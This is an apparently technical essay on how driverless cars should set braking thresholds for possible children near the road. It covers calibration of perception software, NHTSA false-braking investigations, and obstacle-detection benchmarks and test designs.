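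Suppose hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as braking. (This number is illustrative, and a real one would probably be larger.) If the object is already in the car's path, $q$ is 1 and the car should brake when $p$, the probability that the object is a child, is above 0.0001. If the object is on the kerb, and one child in a thousand standing there would step out in front of the car, $q$ is 0.001 and the car should brake when $p$ is above 0.1. The threshold for braking hard for the figure in the red hat is therefore a thousand times higher when it is on the kerb than when it is in the lane.

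The value of $q$ is often harder to estimate than $p$. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models a pedestrian as either staying on the pavement or crossing, and notes that even accurate detection doesn't reveal when someone will become a threat. If a ball has just rolled into the road, $q$ might be 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the threshold for $p$ falls to 1%.

To apply the rule, the planning software needs the classifier's probabilities, not just its winning label. The hypothetical classifier described earlier labelled a crouching child a traffic cone but gave "pedestrian" a probability of 7.4%. If it passes on only "traffic cone", the planning software doesn't receive the 7.4%, which is 740 times the threshold for a child in the lane and slightly below the threshold for one on the kerb.

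The formula leaves out the harm of hitting a cone or a gnome, which is small but not zero. A fuller version adds up $p \times q \times H$ for everything the object might be, so the car may still have good reason to brake for a solid object in its lane even when it is certain the object isn't a child.

### Slowing a little

The car can slow a little instead of braking hard or doing nothing. If slowing a little is a tenth as bad as braking hard and also prevents the harm, the threshold for an object on the kerb falls from 10% to 1%, so the car should slow for the crouching child.

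Slowing a little usually prevents only part of the harm, though. The car can stop in time more often, and it hits less hard when it can't. Suppose this prevents 60% of the harm. The table compares the expected losses for a figure on the kerb, counting both the braking and any remaining harm, in multiples of $B$.

| Probability of a child | Drive on | Slow a little | Brake hard | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
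| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1 | Drive on |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Slow a little |
| 50% | 5 | 2.1 | 1 | Brake hard |

With these numbers, slowing a little is the best choice when $p$ is between about 1.7% and 22.5%. A car that could only drive on or brake hard would pass too fast in the part of this range below 10% and brake too hard in the part above it.

Slowing also gives the car more time to find out what the figure is. It needs about half as far to stop from 20 mph as from 30 mph, so it can get closer before deciding whether to brake hard.

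Some experimental systems already vary how hard they brake. The emergency braking system in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking. In a simulation in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), the car first detected a crossing pedestrian at 55 metres. That was too late to start braking at the intended 67.6 metres, but the car needed only 41.1 metres for a hard stop. It braked at 4 m/s², switched to 7 m/s² when the remaining distance had shrunk to the minimum for a hard stop, and stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

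Both examples base the choice on distance or time, not on how likely the object is to be a person. The second system would respond to an object 55 metres away in the same way whether it was 5% or 100% likely to be a pedestrian, if the software reported it as one.

### Whether 10% means 10%

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Software is calibrated if, among the objects it gives a 10% probability of being a child, 10% are children. A tester can check this by taking, say, 1,000 objects that got a probability of about 10% and counting the children. There should be about 100. If there are 300, the software is underestimating the danger, and the car will brake too rarely even if its developers chose the threshold well.

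Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because it measures only how often the top label is correct. Doubling the crouching child's raw scores left "traffic cone" as the top label but lowered the probability of "pedestrian" from 7.4% to 0.7%. That is below even the 1% threshold for slowing a little, so the car no longer slows down.

Developers can correct overconfidence by testing the software on recordings it was not trained on and rescaling its probabilities to match how often it was right. But this makes the probabilities right only on average, for objects like the ones in those recordings. Suppose the software gives 10,000 objects a 1% probability of being a child, and 100 of them are children, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If 200 of the objects were unfamiliar and 40 of those were children, the true rate was 20% for the unfamiliar objects and about 0.6% for the rest. Because unfamiliar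 objects are rare, the average would not reveal that the car was treating a 20% risk as a 1% risk. Testers should therefore check calibration separately on costumes, crouching children, statues and other objects that the developer did not use for the correction.

Very low probabilities are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the objects the software dismisses are children, a tester would need to examine about 30,000 dismissed objects and find no children among them. Few tests with unfamiliar objects are close to that size.

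Estimates of collision probability have a similar problem. Motro and colleagues favour Monte Carlo sampling, in which the software simulates many possible futures and calculates the share that end in a collision. With 1,000 simulations, the smallest share above zero is 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. A single simulated collision is therefore enough to make the car brake, but a result of zero doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

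Motro and colleagues also calculate that if the estimated probability of a collision is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, using it instead of the true probability raises the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon(H+B)$. If $H$ is 10,000 times $B$, even an error of one percentage point can, in the worst case, add as much expected loss to a single decision as 100 unnecessary stops.

### Combining several images

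As a car approaches the figure in the red hat, it collects many images, which should raise the software's confidence about what the figure is. How much they raise it depends on whether each image adds new information.

Suppose the software starts with a 10% probability that the figure is a child, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each image looks three times as likely to have come from a gnome as from a child. If the errors in the images are independent, the software can divide the odds by three for every image. After ten images, or one second at ten images per second, the odds of a child are 1 to 531,441, or about 2 in a million, which is far below every threshold above.

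But if she really is a child and her pointed hat caused the first mistake, it will probably cause the next nine too. A standard approximation gives the number of independent images that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in any two images, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the ten images provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. The odds of a child then fall only to about 1 to 66, a probability of 1.5%. The car should still slow a little if that would prevent the harm. A hundred images would help little more than ten, because at this correlation any number of images provides less evidence than two independent ones.

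In practice, the correlation is lower between images taken further apart, since the angle, size and background change as the car moves. Ten images spread over 20 metres of road therefore provide more evidence than ten taken while the car waits at a light. A lidar measurement, or seeing the figure turn its head, provides more than another picture of the same hat. Testers can find out whether the software overcounts its evidence without knowing $\rho$. They can take the combined probability at the car's stopping distance, once per approach, and check its calibration as before.

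Human drivers may also build up evidence in this way. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites Markkula's argument that drivers start to brake after accumulating noisy evidence over time, not when a single perception crosses a threshold.

A simpler method is to brake only after several images in a row show a hazard. This removes brief false alarms but delays braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a backup brake that works roughly this way. In trials with crossing traffic and pedestrians, it braked in 799 (1.12%) of the 71,497 cases where it should not have. It failed to brake in 8,387 of the 34,663 collisions it could have avoided, almost a quarter. For a pedestrian 0.4 metres across, the evidence became urgent enough to trigger braking only when the gap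 was already small.

The paper defends this balance by arguing that the car's main system should deal with anyone who stays visible for several scans, leaving the backup to handle sudden intrusions. This is reasonable if the two systems fail on different people. But a child whom the main system has mislabelled may stay visible for a long time without that system responding to her, so she needs the backup.

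Waiting for several images helps avoid false alarms but leaves the car less time to brake, as Uber's one-second delay did. If the first images leave the car unsure, slowing a little immediately reduces this problem by giving it more time to collect evidence before it reaches the object.

### What unneeded braking has cost

Most of the public evidence on the harm from false alarms comes from driver assistance, because far more cars have it than can drive themselves. In February 2022 NHTSA began to investigate Teslas that slowed for no visible reason. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 cars.

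The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,900 incidents from all sources, excluding duplicates, with no crashes or injuries. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

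NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The record is also less reassuring for robotaxis, because Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that.

The reports about Honda's automatic emergency braking are more serious. NHTSA began investigating CR-Vs and Accords in 2022, when it had 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. By April 2024, when it moved the case to a more detailed stage, it had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents across all sources.

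A similar investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, and NHTSA moved it to the same stage in January 2025, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Honda knew of 412 reports that might be related, according to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a summary of the case on a car complaints website. In both cases, Honda suggested that some customers had not properly understood the system. But many CR-V and Accord owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. The outcome of both investigations is unclear.

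These counts can't be turned into rates, because nobody has published how many miles the cars drove or how often they braked correctly. Publicity also affects them, and NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla rose around a recall and news coverage. They do suggest that the harm from braking varies a lot. Slowing by 10 mph unnecessarily on an empty highway does little harm, whereas braking hard in front of a close-following motorcycle can injure its rider, as Zoox's test vehicles showed in 2024. If a vehicle close behind makes braking ten times as harmful, the threshold for $p$ rises tenfold. That could change the decision for a figure on the kerb, but for a figure in the lane it only raises the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the car should still brake for almost anything that might be a child.

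False alarms have troubled automated driving from the start. Prospect's *The driverless car delusion* describes early test cars that stopped suddenly for things like a blowing plastic bag, which led to several rear-end collisions. False alarms can also add up across a fleet. Eliot (2021), in *Misclassifying A Snowman As A Pedestrian Is Troublesome For AI Autonomous Cars*, imagines thousands of cars with the same software all slowing for the same snowmen. Each car loses a few seconds, but the drivers behind may be caught off guard because they see no reason to slow.

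Even perfectly calibrated software would often slow the car for objects that aren't children. Of the objects to which it gives a 1% probability of being a child, about 99 in 100 are something else. If slowing for all of them is worth it, a car that keeps slowing for bins may be working as intended, even if its passengers complain.

### The car that stopped for a bus advertisement

In early 2026 several outlets reported that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because it mistook the actors on a bus advertisement for people in the road. The story comes from John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, and seems to have first appeared in *The Telegraph*. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* summarises that report but doesn't name the operator, place or date.

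Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* blames Waymo in its headline but acknowledges that McDermid did not name the company. The attribution is probably wrong, since the advertisement was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a 2015 film, and Google's project did not take the name Waymo until 2016. Waymo had about 24 cars in London in late January 2026, but humans were still driving them, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). McDermid did speak at a press briefing on driverless taxis around that time, but Science Media Centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London* describes the briefing without mentioning the bus. It remains unknown whose car it was and whether it was in Britain.

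The error is plausible. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a standard object detector labelling people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) lists large advertisements, reflections and clothes in shop windows as sources of false alarms. It notes that tracking can remove some reflections because they may be gone in the next image. An advertisement stays in every image, so tracking alone would increase the software's confidence in the false detection.

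### Whether a child's life can have a price

Many people will object to a formula that puts a child's life and a passenger's delay on the same scale. They may think that no amount of saved time could outweigh a death. They may also point out that the passengers save the time while the child bears a risk she never agreed to.

Every braking threshold implies a judgment about how much worse it is to hit a child than to brake, even if nobody has written that judgment down. If a car brakes only when the probability of hitting a child is above 1 in 10,000, its developers have in effect treated hitting the child as about 10,000 times as bad as braking. Giving the child's life infinite value would lower the threshold to zero. The car would then have to stop for any object with the slightest chance of being a child, so it couldn't drive on most streets.

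A braking threshold can imply a weighing of harms that nobody would defend. The emergency brake in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) acts only if the estimated probability of a collision is above 0.5 and the time needed to brake is more than 99% of the time left. By Motro and colleagues' formula, 0.5 is the right threshold only if hitting a pedestrian is exactly as bad as stopping for nothing, which the system's designers surely did not believe. The system estimates the probability as the share of the pedestrian's predicted positions that overlap with the car's. That share may differ from the true probability, so the threshold could in practice give more or less weight to hitting a pedestrian than the formula implies. But the brake waits until almost the last moment, when it can no longer count on better evidence, so it would not act for a pedestrian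 with an estimated 40% chance of being hit.

This reply shows that developers can't avoid weighing collisions against needless braking, but it doesn't show that they have chosen the right balance or that they should be the ones to choose it. It also doesn't answer the complaint about who takes the risk. A regulator could limit the risk to any one pedestrian regardless of how much time the passengers would save, much as a speed limit applies to drivers who are in a hurry. Such a limit would also imply a trade-off, but the public could see it and argue about it. Outsiders usually can't do that now because companies rarely publish their thresholds. A tester who obtains a threshold can divide 1 by it to estimate how many needless stops are treated as equal to one collision, and then check whether the car applies the same ratio to a child on the kerb as to one in the lane.

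## Testing on recorded and simulated scenes

Testers can run the software on thousands of recorded or simulated scenes without putting anyone at risk. They can use recordings to check what the software reports about an object, and simulations to also check how the car responds, because the simulated street changes as the car brakes and steers. Public benchmarks exist for both, but most measure how well software notices strange objects on the road, which covers a garden gnome in the lane but not a child standing beside the lane.

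### How a benchmark for unknown obstacles works

Researchers train a network on ordinary street scenes, usually from Cityscapes, a collection of pictures in which pixels have one of 19 labels, such as road, car or person. They then test it on pictures containing objects that fit none of the labels, such as a bucket or a chair. The network gives each pixel a score for strangeness, and the researchers compare these scores with outlines that people have drawn around the objects.

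The simplest strangeness score is 1 minus the probability of the winning label. A classifier labelled the crouching child a traffic cone with 90.3% confidence, so she scores only 9.7% and hardly seems strange. Newer methods also check whether part of an image resembles anything in the training pictures. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide, compares each with 1,000 typical patches for every label, and scores a patch as strange if it fits no label well.

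The first widely used benchmark of this kind was Lost and Found, from 2016. Researchers put small objects on streets and drove towards them with a camera. According to Huang and colleagues, the test pictures include nine objects that aren't in the training pictures. For Fishyscapes (2019), researchers reused some Lost and Found pictures and pasted objects into Cityscapes scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track with pictures from the web, for anomalies anywhere in the scene, and another for obstacles staged on the road.

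Benchmarks for detecting unknown objects usually don't treat a child as unknown, because "person" is one of the training labels. If the software flags a toddler in a bear costume as unknown, the car might slow down for her, but the benchmark would count her pixels as false alarms. A good score is therefore evidence that the software can detect a gnome in the lane, but it is little evidence that the software can recognise an unusual child.

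### Average precision and FPR95

Both standard measures start by ranking all the pixels from most to least strange. Imagine the software flagging pixels one at a time from the top of the list. With each pixel, the share of flags that are correct (precision) and the share of obstacle pixels found so far (recall) may change. Average precision (AP) combines the two:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

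Here $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall after $n$ pixels. If a picture's three obstacle pixels rank first, second and fifth, the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/5, and AP is the mean, 86.7%. Random scores give an AP close to the share of obstacle pixels in the test, which is often below 1%.

FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is just low enough to find 95% of the obstacle pixels. Nearly all of the 2.1 million or so pixels in a 2048 × 1024 image are ordinary, so an FPR95 of 1% means about 21,000 wrongly flagged pixels. An object the size of a 1-metre child at 60 metres fills about 230 pixels in the camera used for the earlier calculations. If the software found 95% of those, it would flag about 220 pixels correctly and 21,000 wrongly, so even a very low FPR95 can still leave the object hard to distinguish from the false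 alarms.

Systems can rank differently on the two measures. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, compared several methods on ISSU, a road-scene benchmark from 2025. On its videos of anomalies, an older method called UNO had an AP of 37.2% and an FPR95 of 92.4%, while their own method, SAFe, had an AP of 28.7% and an FPR95 of 20.4%. UNO had the better AP, but to find 95% of the obstacle pixels it had to flag nearly all the other pixels too.

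Both measures are based on pixels rather than objects. Suppose a test has 20 nearby boxes that fill 20,000 pixels each and 50 distant objects that fill 230 each. The distant objects account for less than 3% of the obstacle pixels, so software could miss all 50 and still pass the 95% mark. Testers should therefore also measure the share of objects the software finds at each distance.

### The best camera scores and their limits

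Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan are now close to perfect. On the anomaly track, *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%. On the obstacle track, SAFe reaches 95.5% and 0.04%.

These results don't carry over reliably to other tests. SAFe's AP on the ISSU anomaly videos was 28.7% when it was trained on Cityscapes and 54.2% when it was trained on ISSU's own street scenes, which suggests that unfamiliar streets, and not only unfamiliar objects, cause part of the difficulty. PixOOD does very well on Lost and Found but has an AP of only 68.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. SAFe is also far too slow for a car at present. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels just over 100 metres in that time.

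Mu and colleagues argue that many methods have learned to detect foreign textures because their developers made training examples by pasting in objects from unrelated pictures. A traffic cone has a familiar texture, and it is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. They therefore made more than 6,000 training pictures by moving roadside objects from Cityscapes onto the road. This should help with a gnome in the lane but wouldn't help with a child on the pavement, where people normally are. The method also performs poorly on very small, isolated obstacles. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, its AP is 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD.

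SAFe also uses context in a way that could make it miss a figure on a lawn. A second network marks everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and SAFe then lowers the strangeness of those areas to the minimum for the image. This removes many false alarms from grass and hedges, but if the network marks the figure as part of the lawn, SAFe lowers the figure's strangeness too. On the Lost and Found pictures in Fishyscapes, this step raised AP from 77.2% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. Erasing a few real obstacles would have this effect, but Delić and colleagues don't identify the cause.

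### False alarms beyond the edge of the road

Most of the older benchmarks score only the road region, excluding the sky, buildings and vegetation. Lost and Found has labels for the whole picture, so de Martino and colleagues could score PixOOD on the road alone and on the whole picture, using the same images.

| Area scored | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Road region only | 87.46% | 1.81% |
| Whole image | 0.20% | 70.49% |

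Across the whole image, an FPR95 of 70.49% means nearly 1.5 million pixels are wrongly flagged. De Martino and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in performance entirely to false alarms off the road, which the usual scoring leaves out.

If the software flags most of a front garden as strange, flagging a figure on the lawn gives the car no useful information. If it overlooks the figure, the road-only score doesn't change either. That score would arguably be fair if the car used its map to ignore everything off the road, but then this part of the software would give no warning of a child on the lawn until she reached the road region. Autoware's lane filter can similarly remove a figure on the verge.

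This result comes from one method on one set of pictures, and other methods may work better off the road. Whole-image scores also aren't always near zero. The best version of PixOOD reached an AP of 56.8% over the full frame on railway pictures with digitally added obstacles. Testers should ask for both scores, and for the number of false alarms per image on pavements, verges and gardens.

They should also check that the accuracy and speed figures come from the same settings. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but those images were 640 pixels wide, while the 87.46% came from images 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking an image that much would reduce a distant child from 28 pixels tall to 9, which is less than the height of one patch.

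### Spotting unexpected objects with lidar

The benchmarks above use cameras, but robotaxis often have lidar too. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded unusual objects with eight cameras and a lidar with 128 rows of laser pulses. In 68 of the 70 sequences, they placed the objects on quiet roads themselves, with a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. The other two show objects they came across while driving, such as a bucket on a highway.

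The researchers first examined the training data and chose only objects that did not appear there, even under the label "other". The objects include chairs and a surfboard, but most are less than a metre tall and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average, out of about 100,000 in a whole scan. Three people labelled the points as ordinary, anomalous or uncertain, spending about six hours on each sequence. The scoring leaves out uncertain points, objects beyond 50 metres and objects with fewer than five points.

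The first methods tested did poorly, with an average precision (AP) of 5.2% at best. The networks often labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence. Some of these errors matter less for driving than for the score, since a car that mistakes a chair in its lane for a stopped vehicle should still brake.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, increased average precision on the test set to 61.3%, with a false-positive rate of 3.3% at a 95% true-positive rate. They made artificial obstacles for training by raising patches of road in the lidar scans into irregular lumps, so the network did not need examples of real debris.

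Yet the new method found only 25.6% of the objects in the test set, while a basic method from the original study, whose AP was below 1%, found 26.1%. An object counts as found only if the predicted and true points overlap by at least half, so the software may have detected part of some of the others. Judging by the published scores, the basic method reported about 23 false objects for every real object in the test set, and the new one about 0.4. The large gain in AP on this set therefore came with far fewer false alarms but no more objects found. On the smaller validation set, the new method found 50.5% of the objects and the basic one found 26.6%.

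*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with all eight cameras and reached an average precision of 35.7% on the validation set. Li, Xiang and colleagues had already reported 74.2% on the same set using lidar alone, but *ReinSeg*'s comparison table omits that result. To find 95% of the obstacle points, ReinSeg also flagged 20.55 million ordinary points. This works out to about 10,500 ordinary points flagged per scan, compared with about 42 real obstacle points.

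Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the camera images of each scene, but one of their own checks casts doubt on this. When they gave the software pictures from elsewhere on the same drive, at least 25 metres away, AP fell only to 35.0%. The same lidar software without the added camera network scored 30.0%, so most of the gain remained even when the pictures did not show the object. This check is easy to repeat on any system that is supposed to use cameras to confirm lidar detections.

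### Keeping hold of an obstacle in video

A system can score well on single images but detect an object only intermittently in video, which may delay braking. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 existing methods and two new ones on four sets of video. One of its measures takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip and calculates the share that the software flags in every frame.

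Software that flagged the whole image would score 100% for obstacles. Rai and colleagues therefore also score the background, where this software would get 0%, and take the harmonic mean of the two scores. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, and in this case it would be 0%.

Using video did not reliably make detections steadier. On the Lost and Found dataset, the best video method scored 54.2% for consistency, and a simple single-image method scored 52.1%. On another dataset, the single-image method scored higher, 60.2% to 43.3%. Giving the video method eight frames instead of two cut its average precision from 65.3% to 16.9%. The researchers suggest that the frames, about a third of a second apart, had too little in common.

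The video method did have a clear lead on the largest set, 12,480 frames from Chinese streets, but its consistency score was still only 8.3%. Its FPR95 was 3.9% and its AP was 2.1%. Obstacles fill only about 0.02% of the pixels in that set, so false alarms on 3.9% of the other pixels far outnumber the obstacle pixels.

Rai and colleagues made this set from 51,865 frames that showed cones, bins, poles or tricycles. They removed every obstacle whose centre was not on the road, which ruled out about three quarters of the frames. The discarded frames would be a good starting point for testing how software handles objects at the kerb.

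### Fail2Drive and the fall in success rate

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests the whole process from sensor data to driving. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, but with one deliberate change. The 17 kinds of change include an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, a car parked at an odd angle, and a bus stop displaying a picture of a child.

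The study tested seven research systems that had learned to drive from examples. Six used simulated sensors, while PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of objects from the simulator. The study also ran a rule-based driver with the same information as PlanT 2.0 to check that the routes could be completed.

| System | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
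| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The last column shows the change in success rate divided by the success rate on the standard routes. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the full formula. The seven learned systems' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points.

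Pairing each standard route with an altered version helps separate general weakness from failure on the unexpected. A system that drives badly everywhere has a low success rate on the standard routes, while one that depends on familiar situations has a large drop in success on the altered routes. Of the seven systems, Orion has the smallest drop but fails about half the routes of either kind. PlanT 2.0 has the highest success rate on standard routes and the largest drop on altered ones. A tester needs both the standard success rate and the size of the drop, just as they need the miss rates for both children and adults.

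The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because some of the standard routes contain no hazard. For example, a route with pedestrians walking along the lane is paired with the same road without them, so the drop in score also reflects the difficulty of handling any pedestrian in the lane. For the four strongest systems, the combined score for success and driving quality fell by 53.6% on average in the category that includes this scenario, where most of the standard routes have no hazard. It fell by only 7.2% in the category where a mostly familiar braking situation changes in appearance, such as an animal crossing instead of a person, so that figure is the better guide to what happens when only the object changes.

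In Fail2Drive, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. They might also have trouble with a crouching child whose legs are hidden, but Fail2Drive doesn't test this.

Several failures clearly had nothing to do with recognising objects. PlanT 2.0 had the position of every object, yet its combined score at construction sites dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to steer round cones rather than round anything that blocked the lane. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed. When a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a street, blocked the road, the scores of all four of the strongest systems, including one with lidar, fell from about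 100 to 0.

In Fail2Drive, a car is supposed to drive on normally past a printed image of a child, and also past a crowd standing on the pavement. The second rule is a poor one for a test involving children, because a car that slows a little for a child at the kerb may be doing the right thing.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator, whose pictures are only roughly realistic. The systems are also research models, so their success rates don't directly measure how well robotaxis perform.

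### Weighting errors by their consequences

Testers who have only recordings can't see what the car would have hit, but they can give each error a weight that reflects its likely effect. One common basis is time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The weighted miss rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the software missed person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight. In the hypothetical test below, the weight is 1 divided by the time to collision in seconds, or zero for people who are not on a collision course.

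| Where the people are | Number | Weight of each | Missed by system A | Missed by system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's path, 2 seconds away | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| In the car's path, 5 seconds away | 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not on a collision course | 70 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Each system misses 10 of the 100 people. If the two systems' correct detections and false alarms also fall in the same order when ranked by confidence, their AP is identical, because AP does not depend on which people the software missed. The weighted miss rate is 4% for A and 38% for B.

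A car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres in 2 seconds, roughly its stopping distance under the slower braking assumptions. System B could therefore hit as many as six people, unless label-free obstacle detection makes the car brake. System A has time to detect the two people it missed, who are still 67 metres away.

This weighting doesn't penalise a system for failing to detect a child standing still at the kerb, because she isn't on a collision course. But she could step out a second later. A tester can correct this by calculating the weighting for her as if she were about to step into the lane, perhaps reduced to reflect how rarely children do.

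A second approach measures how much a perception error changes the car's plan. The tester runs the planning software once with the objects the perception software reported and once with the objects actually there. If the car would pass the child at 30 mph with the first list and 20 mph with the second, the error has a weight of 10 mph. This also works for false alarms, since mistaking a gnome for a child may make the car slow down unnecessarily.

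But the result depends on the planning software. If the software would drive past a child at the kerb at full speed whatever her label, mislabelling her doesn't change the car's behaviour, so the error gets a weight of zero. A car that doesn't respond to anyone beside the road would therefore get the best score. Testers should repeat the calculation with a second, more cautious planner and also report the unweighted miss rate.

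### Building a test set of children and look-alikes

None of these benchmarks directly compares a child with a similar object, so a tester will probably have to build a test set. Each street scene in the set has three versions, one with a child, one with a gnome and one with neither. Everything else stays the same, including the light, the traffic and the car's starting speed. The gnome should match the child in height, colours and posture. The tester can then replace the gnome with the other test objects listed earlier.

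Changing one object in a scene is easiest in a simulator. Fail2Drive's free toolbox lets users do this without rewriting the scenario, and it includes pictures of a running child in two sizes. Users can also run its rule-based driver to check that a scene is fair. That driver is given the position of every object, so if it still hits the child, the scene doesn't test recognition.

Two real recordings of a street are never identical, so the tester may have to insert the objects digitally. The tester should insert the child and the gnome in the same way and, for the empty version, paste in a piece of the same lawn or pavement, so that any effect of the editing applies to all three versions.

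Testers should place the figure in at least three positions on each street: in the lane, at the kerb and a few metres back on a lawn. Forty streets, three positions and three versions of the figure make 360 approaches. Each approach should begin at least 60 metres away, and the tester should record the software's output at several fixed distances, including the car's stopping distance. Movement should be tested separately by comparing a child who steps out with the same child standing still, because a child who steps out differs from a gnome in both appearance and movement.

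The tester then scores detection, label and action separately. Suppose the car approaches a child at the kerb on all 40 streets. By the time it reaches the stopping distance, the software has a stable track of the child in 38 cases, and the right label in 28 of those. The car slows in 27 of the 28 cases with the right label and in 2 of the 10 with the wrong one. A single score of 29 out of 40 would not distinguish the 8 failures that involved a wrong label from the 2 missed detections and the 1 failure to respond to a correct label.

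The car's speed in the empty version is its normal speed for that street, so the tester can count the car as slowing if it passes the figure at, say, 5 mph or more below that speed. Comparing the child and gnome versions then gives four possible results. The numbers are from the same hypothetical example.

| Slows for the child | Slows for the gnome | Streets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 25 | The car responds differently to the two, as it should |
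| Yes | Yes | 4 | The car is cautious about both, at the cost of a false alarm |
| No | No | 9 | The car is not cautious enough about either |
| No | Yes | 2 | The car has the two the wrong way round |

Lowering the braking threshold may solve the problem on many of the nine streets where the car slowed for neither figure. The two streets in the last row deserve attention first, because the software there evidently treated the gnome as a greater risk than the child, and a threshold low enough to protect the child might make the car slow for almost everything.

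The developer must not train on these scenes. Fail2Drive has the same rule for its scenarios, and Nekrasov and colleagues keep the labels of their test set private. A tester who shows the developer individual failures should replace the streets where they occurred before the next round of testing.

The tester should compare some simulated scenes with recordings of similar real ones. If the software first detects a simulated child at 45 metres and a real one at 30, the simulated detection scores are too high. The tester can still use the simulator to study how the car responds after detecting the child, if they delay the simulated detection until the car is 30 metres away.

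## Testing with dummies and judging the record on public roads

Track tests use the car's real sensors and brakes, with a physical dummy in place of a child for safety. On public roads, cars encounter real children, but testers can't choose when this happens, and the public hears about few of the encounters.

### The child dummy

The usual child dummy for braking tests represents a seven-year-old. According to a data sheet from the equipment maker Messring (2025), it is 1.12 metres tall and 28 centimetres wide at the shoulders, and it weighs 3 kilograms, light enough for a car to hit it at up to 60 km/h. A carrier moves it across the track at 5 km/h while its legs swing.

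A toddler is a harder target than the dummy. With the camera used in the earlier calculations, the dummy is about 75 pixels tall at 25 metres and a 90-centimetre toddler is about 60, so the toddler has to be 5 metres closer to appear as tall.

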